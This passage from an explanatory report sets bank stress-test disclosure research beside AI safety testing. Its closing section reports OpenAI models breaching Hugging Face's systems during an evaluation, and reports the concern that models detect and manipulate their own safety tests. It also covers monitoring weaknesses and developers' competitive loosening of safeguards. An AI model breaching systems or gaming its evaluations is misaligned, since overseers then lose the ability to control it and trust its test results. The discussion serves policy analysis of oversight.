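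The harm may be smaller still, because a single withdrawal destroys a bank in this game. If 30 percent of students withdraw and partners choose independently, 51 percent of banks suffer a run. With disclosure in the strong outlook, the same calculation gives about 50 percent. Disclosure moved runs from good banks to poor ones without making them more common, and the average depositor would earn about 418 per round instead of 372. The students' actual pay was also higher with disclosure, at €17.96 against €16.39, although this included an attendance fee and rewards for guessing what their partners would do.

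In Bouvard and colleagues' model, silence in good times is better because it prevents every run. In the experiment, silence prevented only about half of the runs, so the results support disclosure in bad times more strongly than silence in good times.

This result could differ for a bank with many depositors, which can usually survive some withdrawals. Suppose a bank fails only if more than half of its depositors leave, and depositors behave as the students did. In the strong outlook, no bank would fail under silence, but the worst 3 of the 11 types would fail under disclosure. In the weak outlook, every bank would fail under silence, but disclosure would save the best 2 types. Both parts of Bouvard and colleagues' advice would then hold.

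However, people might behave differently in a larger group. Chakravarty and colleagues cite an experiment by Arifovic and others in which groups of 10 and groups of 70 to 90 withdrew at similar rates when waiting seemed fairly safe. But other researchers have found that in games where one person's withdrawal would ruin everyone, larger groups tend to end up with everybody withdrawing.

### How much risk depositors accept

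In Bouvard and colleagues' model, investors stay only if staying would be worthwhile even if half of the others left. A student following this rule would expect an average return of half of R from waiting and 300 from withdrawing, so she would wait only if R was at least 600. A bolder student might wait whenever R was at least 400, trusting her partner to do the same. The two rules lead to very different withdrawal rates.

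| Outlook and policy | Cautious rule (600) | Bold rule (400) | Students' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, silence | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Weak, disclosure | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| Strong, silence | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| Strong, disclosure | 55% | 18% | 34% |

The students' behavior was much closer to the bold rule. If they had followed the cautious rule, disclosure would have had no effect on withdrawals when the outlook was weak and would have reduced them when it was strong. Instead, disclosure increased withdrawals when the outlook was strong.

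The cautious rule comes from global games, in which each investor has her own slightly inaccurate estimate. The students who saw R all saw the same exact figure, and theory allows more than one outcome when information is shared. The experiment therefore doesn't refute Bouvard and colleagues' reasoning, but it suggests that their formula may put the threshold for disclosure in the wrong place. If creditors are as bold as these students, regulators can safely stay silent at a larger share of weak banks than the formula indicates.

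Real short-term lenders are probably more cautious than the students. A deposit of 400 was worth about €5.33, and a student who waited could double it. A fund that lends to a bank overnight earns very little interest by staying and could lose a large sum, so it has much less reason to take the risk.

### What depositors expect of one another

Returns from 300 to 500 were possible in both the weak and the strong outlook. A published return of 450 was good news in the weak outlook, where the average was 250, and bad news in the strong one. Chakravarty and colleagues could therefore compare students who received the same information as good news with students who received it as bad news. They also paid students for accurate guesses about how likely their partners were to withdraw.

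| Published return | Expected chance that partner withdraws (good news / bad news) | Students' own withdrawals (good news / bad news) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 75% / 70% | 91% / 89% |
| 350 | 63% / 67% | 78% / 80% |
| 400 | 43% / 52% | 58% / 62% |
| 450 | 28% / 42% | 32% / 44% |
| 500 | 24% / 30% | 26% / 30% |

When a return of 400 or 450 was bad news, students trusted their partners significantly less. They also withdrew somewhat more often, but those differences could easily be due to chance. These results weakly support Moreno and Takalo's warning that publication calms investors only if the news is better than expected. Investors who learn that a bank is sound but worse than they had hoped may worry mainly that other investors will withdraw.

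The withdrawal rate falls steadily as the return rises, with no sudden drop from everyone leaving to nobody leaving. Most of the models have such a drop, which is why passing one weak bank too many can make every passing bank lose its funding. If real depositors differ from one another as much as the students did, passing slightly too many weak banks would make the passing banks lose only some of their deposits, and the regulator might have time to correct the mistake.

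Students who could not see R were more likely to withdraw if their previous partner had withdrawn, even though they now had a different partner. Among students who could see R, the previous partner's choice made no significant difference. Published information therefore seems to have replaced rumours about other people's behaviour. The general-run model leaves out this advantage of disclosure because its investors all choose once, at the same time, and so never see what others did before.

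Public announcements can coordinate people even when they contain no information about a bank. Chakravarty and colleagues describe an experiment by Arifovic and Jiang in which depositors saw a random forecast of how many of them would withdraw. The depositors tended to follow the forecast when they were very unsure what the others would do. This supports Diamond's suggestion that a newspaper story can start a run even among readers who know it is wrong. In other experiments, Cornand and Heinemann found that people gave public information too much weight compared with their own, as Goldstein and Sapra feared. Baeriswyl and Cornand found that people did this less when the public information was vague or reached only some of them.

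### Detailed results and linked banks

*Public Information Precision and Coordination Failure* (Banerjee and Maier, 2016) describes an experiment comparing publishing totals with publishing figures for each bank. Depositors received imprecise private information about each of five banks. Some also saw one public figure covering all five, while others saw a separate public figure for each bank.

Banerjee and Maier found that depositors who saw separate figures were more likely to fail to coordinate, which here means a run. Runs were also more common than theory predicted. Banerjee and Maier relate their results to the Federal Reserve's decision to publish detailed stress test results for distressed banks.

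According to Chakravarty and colleagues, more detail caused more runs when the public information was worse than a certain level and fewer when it was better. This is consistent with their advice to disclose in bad times, which is based on the condition of the average bank rather than on any particular result. The students in their own experiment also ran more when a low return became public. Disclosure still helped overall when the outlook was weak because almost everyone would have withdrawn anyway, so bad results could do little further harm and good results could save some banks.

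*Bank instability* (Koenig-Kersting, Trautmann and Vlahu, 2022) found that more precise disclosure helped strong banks and hurt weaker ones that were still solvent. This harm matters because the argument for withholding results depends on weak banks being worth saving, and these banks were.

Some of the depositors in this experiment had money in banks with economic links to other banks. Koenig-Kersting and colleagues found that depositors took the links into account and correctly judged when news about one bank was relevant to another. This is reassuring for a regulator who fears that naming one weak bank will frighten the creditors of all the others, but less so if many banks hold similar assets, because creditors are then right to treat bad news about one as bad news about the rest.

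Withdrawals at one bank can affect more banks than published results do. In *Understanding Bank-Run Contagion*, Brown, Trautmann and Vlahu (2017) found that when the strength of two banks was linked, withdrawals at one led to withdrawals at the other because depositors came to expect a run at their own bank. In an earlier experiment by Chakravarty and colleagues, a run at one bank sometimes influenced depositors at another even when the banks were not linked. A regulator that names a weak bank may therefore need to worry more about the visible run that follows than about the published figures.

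None of these results shows what happens when a regulator chooses whether to publish after seeing how bad things are. In the experiment by Chakravarty and colleagues, disclosure was fixed for each group, so students could learn nothing from the regulator's silence. The experiment therefore tests the models with full commitment, but not Bouvard and colleagues' warning that a regulator without commitment will stay silent for too long. Chakravarty and colleagues suggest making the regulator a player in the game, first with a duty to tell the truth and then without one. The students' banks also did not insure one another, so the experiment does not test whether disclosure destroys such insurance, as it does in Goldstein and Leitner's model.

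### Whether supervisors ease off in downturns

In Shapiro and Zeng's theory, regulators can become either softer or tougher when the economy weakens. The longest record of how strict regulators are comes from ordinary bank examinations. American examiners give each bank a confidential CAMEL (later CAMELS) rating, which covers its capital, assets, management, earnings and liquidity. They also classify individual loans as doubtful or worse.

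Banks deserve lower ratings in a downturn because their borrowers are in trouble. To show that supervisors have become tougher, a researcher therefore needs to find that a bank in the same condition would have received a better rating in another year. *Did U.S. Bank Supervisors Get Tougher During the Credit Crunch?* (Berger, Kyle and Scalise, 2000) compares the credit crunch of 1989 to 1992, when bank lending was weak, with the boom of 1993 to 1998.

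Berger and colleagues found modest evidence that bank supervisors were tougher during the credit crunch and easier during the boom. These changes in toughness affected the classification of 1 percent or less of loans and the ratings of about 3 percent of banks. Berger and colleagues also found some evidence that the changes affected lending, but this effect was small too.

This result is compatible with Shapiro and Zeng's theory if supervisors in the credit crunch cared more about risk than about lending. A simpler explanation involves no concern for reputation. A research note from the Federal Reserve repeats the common view that banks make their worst loans late in a boom, partly because banks and regulators have become less alert to risk. Supervisors surprised by the resulting losses may then become stricter. The note warns that overly strict ratings could hold back the economy.

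The credit crunch is an imperfect guide to how regulators design stress tests in a panic. Examiners keep their ratings confidential, so a low rating is less likely to cause a run than a published failure. A supervisor might be strict with a bank in private and still avoid embarrassing it in public. The study covers many banks but only one downturn and one boom, which may have differed for reasons unrelated to the economy, such as changes in the law.

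Comparing two regulators' examinations of the same bank avoids some of these problems. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) studied certain American banks that federal and state supervisors must take turns examining at fixed intervals. Because the law sets the timing, a bank can't choose the more lenient examiner when it is in trouble. The two supervisors also apply the same rules.

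Federal supervisors were much stricter than state ones. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that the Federal Reserve made 76 percent of the downgrades at the state banks it oversaw, and state regulators made the rest. At state banks overseen by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the federal share was 65 percent. These gaps are far larger than the changes between boom and downturn that Berger and colleagues found, although the studies measure strictness differently. They suggest that who runs a test may matter more than when it is run.

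State regulators objected to some of the data and pointed out that two of the four researchers worked for the Federal Reserve System. The number of downgrades also does not show which supervisor was right, since the federal examiners could have been too harsh. But Agarwal and colleagues found that banks with more lenient state regulators were more likely to get into severe trouble later, which suggests that leniency left real problems uncorrected.

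Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how much each regulator cares about the local economy and partly to differences in staff and money. They found no evidence that corruption explains it, including the idea that state examiners are lenient with banks because they hope to work for them. Concern for the local economy resembles the motive in Shapiro and Zeng's model, where a regulator passes weak banks to keep them lending. If that concern grows when local businesses are struggling, state regulators should become more lenient in a downturn. The average difference between the two regulators can't show whether they do, because it would exist even if neither ever changed its standards.

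Studies of actual stress tests mostly compare banks with one another rather than crises with calm times. Schneider and colleagues compared the fall in capital projected by the Federal Reserve's models for each bank with the fall projected by the bank's own model. Relative to the banks' own projections, the Federal Reserve's were harsher for large trading banks than for other banks, by almost 1.5 percentage points of risk-weighted assets. Large trading banks were also more likely to fail the test than other banks with the same numerical result, because the Federal Reserve looked more closely at how they managed risk.

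This result counts against the idea that regulators protect the banks whose failure would do the most damage, and it fits Shapiro and Zeng's finding that a regulator tempted to be lenient tests a bank more accurately when its collapse would be costly. Schneider and colleagues also found no sign that lobbying made the numerical part of the test easier. Banks with connections to regulators were somewhat less likely to fail the part in which regulators judged their management, but the researchers put little weight on this because such connections had weak effects elsewhere.

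They worry more about calm times. As the financial crisis has receded, public pressure for strict oversight has fallen, and regulators have relaxed limits on payouts and disclosed less about the tests. This and the boom of the 1990s both suggest that regulators may be most inclined to ease off when banks look healthy. The models of lenient regulators focus on the temptation to save a weak bank or keep it lending, and mostly leave out this gradual loss of vigilance.

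### How depositors respond to bank information

All the arguments about disclosure assume that creditors act on what they learn about a bank. Chen, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in *Bank transparency and deposit flows* (2022), using data on American commercial banks from 1994 to 2019. They found that uninsured deposits responded more strongly to news about a bank's performance when the bank was more transparent. They also linked transparency to banks' deposit rates, methods of funding investments and profitability.

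When depositors respond more strongly to bank performance, one bank can benefit while another suffers. Suppose that when profitability falls by 1 point, an opaque bank loses 1 percent of its uninsured deposits and a transparent bank loses 3 percent, and that each gains the same percentage when profitability rises by 1 point. Greater transparency then makes deposits less stable at both good and bad banks, even if the banking system as a whole loses no deposits.

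The result supports the assumption that depositors use information, but it doesn't show that they use it more in a crisis. The years from 1994 to 2019 were mostly calm, with only one major American banking crisis. An average over this period could also hide the threshold that matters in the models. If depositors ignored bad news until a bank was close to failing and then all withdrew their money, a researcher averaging across healthy and weak banks would find only a moderate response.

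Laboratory results hint that people respond most to differences among banks in the middle. The survival of these banks depended on what the students' partners did, and students reacted to differences among them in both good and bad times. Raising the published return from 350 to 450 cut withdrawals from 78 to 32 percent in the weak outlook and from 80 to 44 percent in the strong one. In the weak outlook, news made little difference at the worst banks because nearly everyone withdrew anyway.

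Some creditors may also learn which banks are weak without an official test. *Micro-evidence from a System-wide Financial Meltdown* (Blickle, Brunnermeier and Luck, 2019) studies the run on German banks in 1931, when there was no deposit insurance. Early in the crisis, changes in interbank deposits predicted which banks would later get into trouble. This contradicts the assumption, common in the models, that creditors learn about individual banks only from the regulator. It also makes withholding test results less useful, because well-informed banks can withdraw from a weak one while other depositors still know nothing.

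The German evidence is about banks that lend to other banks, and these lenders are probably better informed than the public. In Correia and colleagues' American data, depositors ran on both strong and weak banks. Professional lenders may therefore learn little from a stress test, while ordinary depositors may learn a great deal, although deposit insurance now gives most of these depositors less reason to use the results.

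*A Tale of Two Runs*, an article in the *Journal of Finance*, explains why there is little research on how depositors respond to a bank's insolvency risk. Researchers rarely obtain records of individual depositors, their relationship with the bank and their withdrawals during a run, and they lack a clear measure of the bank's risk before the run. A published stress test could provide that measure, but only if it identifies some weak banks, and no bank failed the 2025 US test.

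## Whether AI safety testing faces similar pressure

The developer of an advanced AI model tests before release whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-protected computers or work against the people using it. Like a bank supervisor, the developer has to decide how strict to make the test, how much of the result to publish and how to respond to a bad result. It may have to make these decisions when a rival is about to overtake it or the public is frightened of AI.

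### Who runs the tests and who decides

Developers test their own models and sometimes let outsiders check them. METR, a nonprofit, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026. Its staff also spent three weeks at each company attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents, and found new weaknesses in both companies' systems.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its own experts write the report, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether it is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If a model crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important evidence, an outside reviewer must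 see the evidence and publish an opinion. The policy does not give the reviewer power to stop a release.

The law also requires some disclosure. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that lawmakers in California, the EU and New York built on safety frameworks that developers had already adopted voluntarily. To the extent that a law only holds a developer to its own framework, the developer can loosen its obligations by rewriting that framework.

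### Competition and alarm

An AI developer can face at least two kinds of bad times. One is intense competition, when a developer could lose its lead through a short delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

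The other is public alarm after an incident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, cites two developments that underscored the growing risks, the breach and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. In September, METR's president submitted written testimony about the breach to the US Senate.

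Competition and alarm can occur at once, as they did in 2026, but they create different incentives. Competition discourages strict tests, because a developer that fails its own model loses time. Distrust does a developer more harm when people are alarmed, so a careful developer has a reason to show what it has found.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both address competition in their safety policies. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to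 the adjustment clause.

Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10, with OpenAI at 8 and the careless rival at 4. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, OpenAI could drop to 5. The condition about overall risk might rule that out, but OpenAI would judge whether it did. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its 2025 framework, but OpenAI still referred readers to that framework when it assessed Astra in September.

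Anthropic made a larger change. According to GovAI, its first policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

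Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace and the world may become less safe. Suppose two developers each serve half the market, and the careful one's model would cause two serious incidents a year while its rival's would cause four. If the careful developer holds its model back and all its customers switch to the rival, the total rises from six incidents to eight. If fewer than half of them switch, the total falls. The argument therefore depends on how many customers would switch, and a developer deciding whether to pause has a commercial reason to assume that most would.

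Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, makes its commitments to delay depend on what its competitors are doing:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All its closest rivals have strong safeguards | Delay as needed to match or exceed them |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
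| The race is close and some rivals have weak safeguards | No specific commitment to delay |

The policy lists the first three situations, and the fourth is the remaining case. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, and it has separate safety plans that it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. Even so, its firmest promises cover the situations where they are easiest to keep. The policy is therefore state-dependent, and it may become less strict as competition increases.

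Anthropic could be more lenient and more open at the same time. If risk across the industry is high, it may still justify going ahead partly on the grounds that its models add little to the risk that other developers already impose. It must then publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to alert the public. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

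These clauses show that developers expect competition to put pressure on their safeguards, but not that either company has relaxed one because of it. Anthropic wrote in July that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

### Whether the tests have become shorter or easier

There is little direct evidence on how long safety tests take. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from early 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

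A shorter review is not necessarily more lenient. OpenAI's 2025 framework relies on automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews, and automation can run the same checks in less time. Testing more often can also make each test worse. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced its staff to put frequency ahead of thoroughness.

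Changes to the standard for passing are harder for outsiders to judge in AI safety testing than in bank stress tests. Anthropic's first safety policy included numerical requirements, such as spending 1 percent of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities. In 2024 the company replaced some of these with general expectations, explaining that specific methods soon became outdated. The explanation is reasonable, but the change makes it harder to notice if a test becomes easier. In American bank stress tests, anyone can check whether unemployment in the scenario rises by at least four percentage points.

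Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research on July 8, 2026, a week before the date of the models assessed in its August Risk Report. The revision clarified that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic said the threshold had been difficult to define. When a developer changes a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the new definition is better or just more lenient.

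### The redacted assessment of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff. In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

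In the clearest case of competition limiting what the public learns from an AI safety assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing it as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow this progress, so readers got an estimate of the current speed but little of the evidence on whether it would last.

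Redactions had mattered less earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, with a few noted exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report that March and saw five passages that the public version left out. But the earlier studies were about AI systems misbehaving, while the November one was about how to develop AI faster, which is what rivals would most like to know. The increase in redactions may reflect this change of subject more than an increase in competition.

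Anthropic's August report shows how a developer can reveal little without saying anything false. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

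The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", would be true whether the factor was 1.3 or 1.97, so readers could not use it to tell a company on the edge of its threshold from one far below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

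In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's November assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Cotra also cited a securities filing from the same week, in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The outside assessment gave the public a more accurate picture than the August report had, even though most of the evidence was hidden.

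### Developers that disclosed more or slowed down

Other cases suggest the opposite. OpenAI published its own account of the Hugging Face breach. In August, it warned that Astra might meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking, and on September 1 its *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

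OpenAI could probably not have kept the breach quiet for long, since the victim was another company. The announcement about Astra is better evidence of willingness to disclose, because only OpenAI had run the evaluations. The company also accepted some disadvantages for the sake of safety. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent computing overhead. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI's leaders say they weakened their competitive position by pausing both training and evaluation of their most capable models to work on safety.

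Anthropic slowed down without a public incident forcing it to. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the announcement on November 30. The company delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

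If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead. Its policy committed it to delay only if it considered itself clearly ahead or thought all its closest rivals had stronger safeguards. The decision is therefore evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always prevent a company from delaying. It is weaker evidence than a delay that outsiders could verify, because only the company knows when it would otherwise have been ready to start.

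Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that good safety practices can also help a company compete. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in adopting those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" but accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is also very real. His company, Anthropic, profits from its reputation for safety, and he gives no figures showing which effect is stronger.

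These few cases suggest that developers disclose more after an alarm and less when the information would help a rival. This conclusion is tentative, because both pressures were high for most of 2026 and nobody can observe what the developers would have done without them.

### Applying the banking arguments to AI

The models of stress tests were built for banks, so applying them to AI developers is an inference. Applied to AI, the argument about runs on the whole banking system would be that, after an incident, people who can't tell careful developers from careless ones will turn against all of them. Customers might stop using AI for sensitive work, or a legislature might restrict every developer. Publishing each developer's results separately would protect the careful ones and let lawmakers restrict only the careless ones.

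Part of this argument applies to AI developers. Amodei's race to the top works only if recruits and customers can see who is careful, and they need this information most when alarm makes them suspicious of everyone. But a depositor runs because other depositors' withdrawals may leave nothing for her. A business that uses an AI model loses little when another customer cancels, so it has no reason to leave before others do. Distrust should therefore build gradually, without the sudden collapse that makes silence so harmful in Bouvard and colleagues' model. Investors could be an exception. A developer that constantly needs new money for computing power could fail because each investor expects the others to stop funding it.

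Disclosure protects careful developers only if they differ from the rest. The METR president's Senate testimony covered industry-wide patterns in AI agent risks as well as the Hugging Face breach. If all developers use similar training methods and have similar weaknesses, detailed results could confirm the public's suspicion of all of them.

The argument about leniency fits AI more closely. Shapiro and Zeng's regulator passes a bank with a bad loan to keep the bank lending. A developer may likewise release a model with weak safeguards to stay in the race, and may sincerely believe that society would be worse off if a careless rival led. Failing a bank does less good when capital is scarce. For a developer, the scarce resource is time. When rivals are close behind, it may feel unable to spend the months needed to repair a model, which makes an inconvenient test result less useful to it.

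Developers also face a commitment problem because each can rewrite its own rules. Anthropic's board can change the company's safety policy, although it must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the company must publish the changes. A rule that binds every developer would reduce the temptation to weaken safeguards, since developers that kept them would not lose ground to those that didn't. OpenAI's proposal for shared safety checks rests on this reasoning. Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and limit how fast AI can improve itself.

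Withheld information may look like bad news in AI as well. Mowshowitz infers from METR's assessment that the redacted evidence for rapid acceleration is stronger than the public evidence. METR had indicated this, but readers may draw the same conclusion when nobody explains a redaction.

Competition makes it harder to infer that a redaction hides something alarming. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a developer's evidence is alarming, and that the developer redacts alarming evidence 90 percent of the time. If it redacts reassuring evidence only 10 percent of the time, a reader who sees a redaction should be 79 percent sure that it hides something alarming. If fear of rivals leads the developer to redact reassuring evidence 60 percent of the time, the figure falls to 39 percent. Intense competition therefore reduces suspicion of developers that hide alarming evidence, because many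 developers with reassuring evidence also have a reason to redact it.

Anthropic's policy limits this problem by requiring the company to disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a reason for it, and to publish on a regular schedule, so that publication itself reveals little. The company must also publish an extra analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed in public. These rules have advantages similar to those of an annual stress test, though a company can drop its own policy more easily than a regulator can ignore the law.

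### Where the comparison fails

A bad result makes a bank less attractive to creditors, but a dangerous capability can make an AI model more attractive to customers. A company that protects computer networks may want a model that finds unknown security flaws, and such companies learned that Astra could do this from the announcement that it met the Critical threshold. The danger is mostly to people other than the developer and its customers. Disclosing a dangerous capability should therefore hurt the developer less than a failed test hurts a bank, and the market will do less to discipline the developer. News that a model's safeguards are weak is closer to a bad bank result, because customers have reason to worry about using such a model themselves.

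The tester's interests also differ between banking and AI. In most of the banking models, the regulator is lenient only for the economy's sake, while an AI developer that tests itself also gains money and prestige by passing. Agarwal and colleagues found large differences between federal and state examiners of the same banks, so who does the testing probably matters in AI too. Outside evaluators are a partial solution. Anthropic requires its reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, and has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. But METR could see the November evidence only because Anthropic chose to share it.

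AI models can also interfere with their own tests. Anthropic warns in its policy that its systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Banks can change their portfolios to do better in a stress test, but a loan performs the same whether or not it is being tested. A model that passes may have recognised the test, so publishing more detail about its result would not make that result more reliable.

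An AI safety test can itself do harm, as it did in the Hugging Face breach, whereas a supervisor can estimate how a bank would fare in a severe recession without causing one. METR has argued since January 2025 that AI models can be dangerous before public release, because developers use them internally. Stopping a release therefore removes only part of the danger.

Finally, publishing AI safety evidence can help rivals and attackers. Details of how a developer trains its models could help rivals catch up, and a closer race would put more pressure on every developer's safeguards. Attackers could exploit a weakness in a monitoring system if its details were published. Publishing a bank's projected losses can also do harm, but it doesn't make other banks more capable of causing harm.

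For this reason, the useful choice in AI is often who sees the evidence. A developer can publish its conclusions and show the evidence to people who can check it. Anthropic already does some of this within the company. Since July 2026 it has had to give the fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees; before that, it had to give it to all staff with regular clearance. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it. Legislators who had the evidence could decide whether to restrain every developer at once, which no single company can do. It is less certain that they would keep the evidence confidential, and developers who expected it to leak might share less with the next evaluator.
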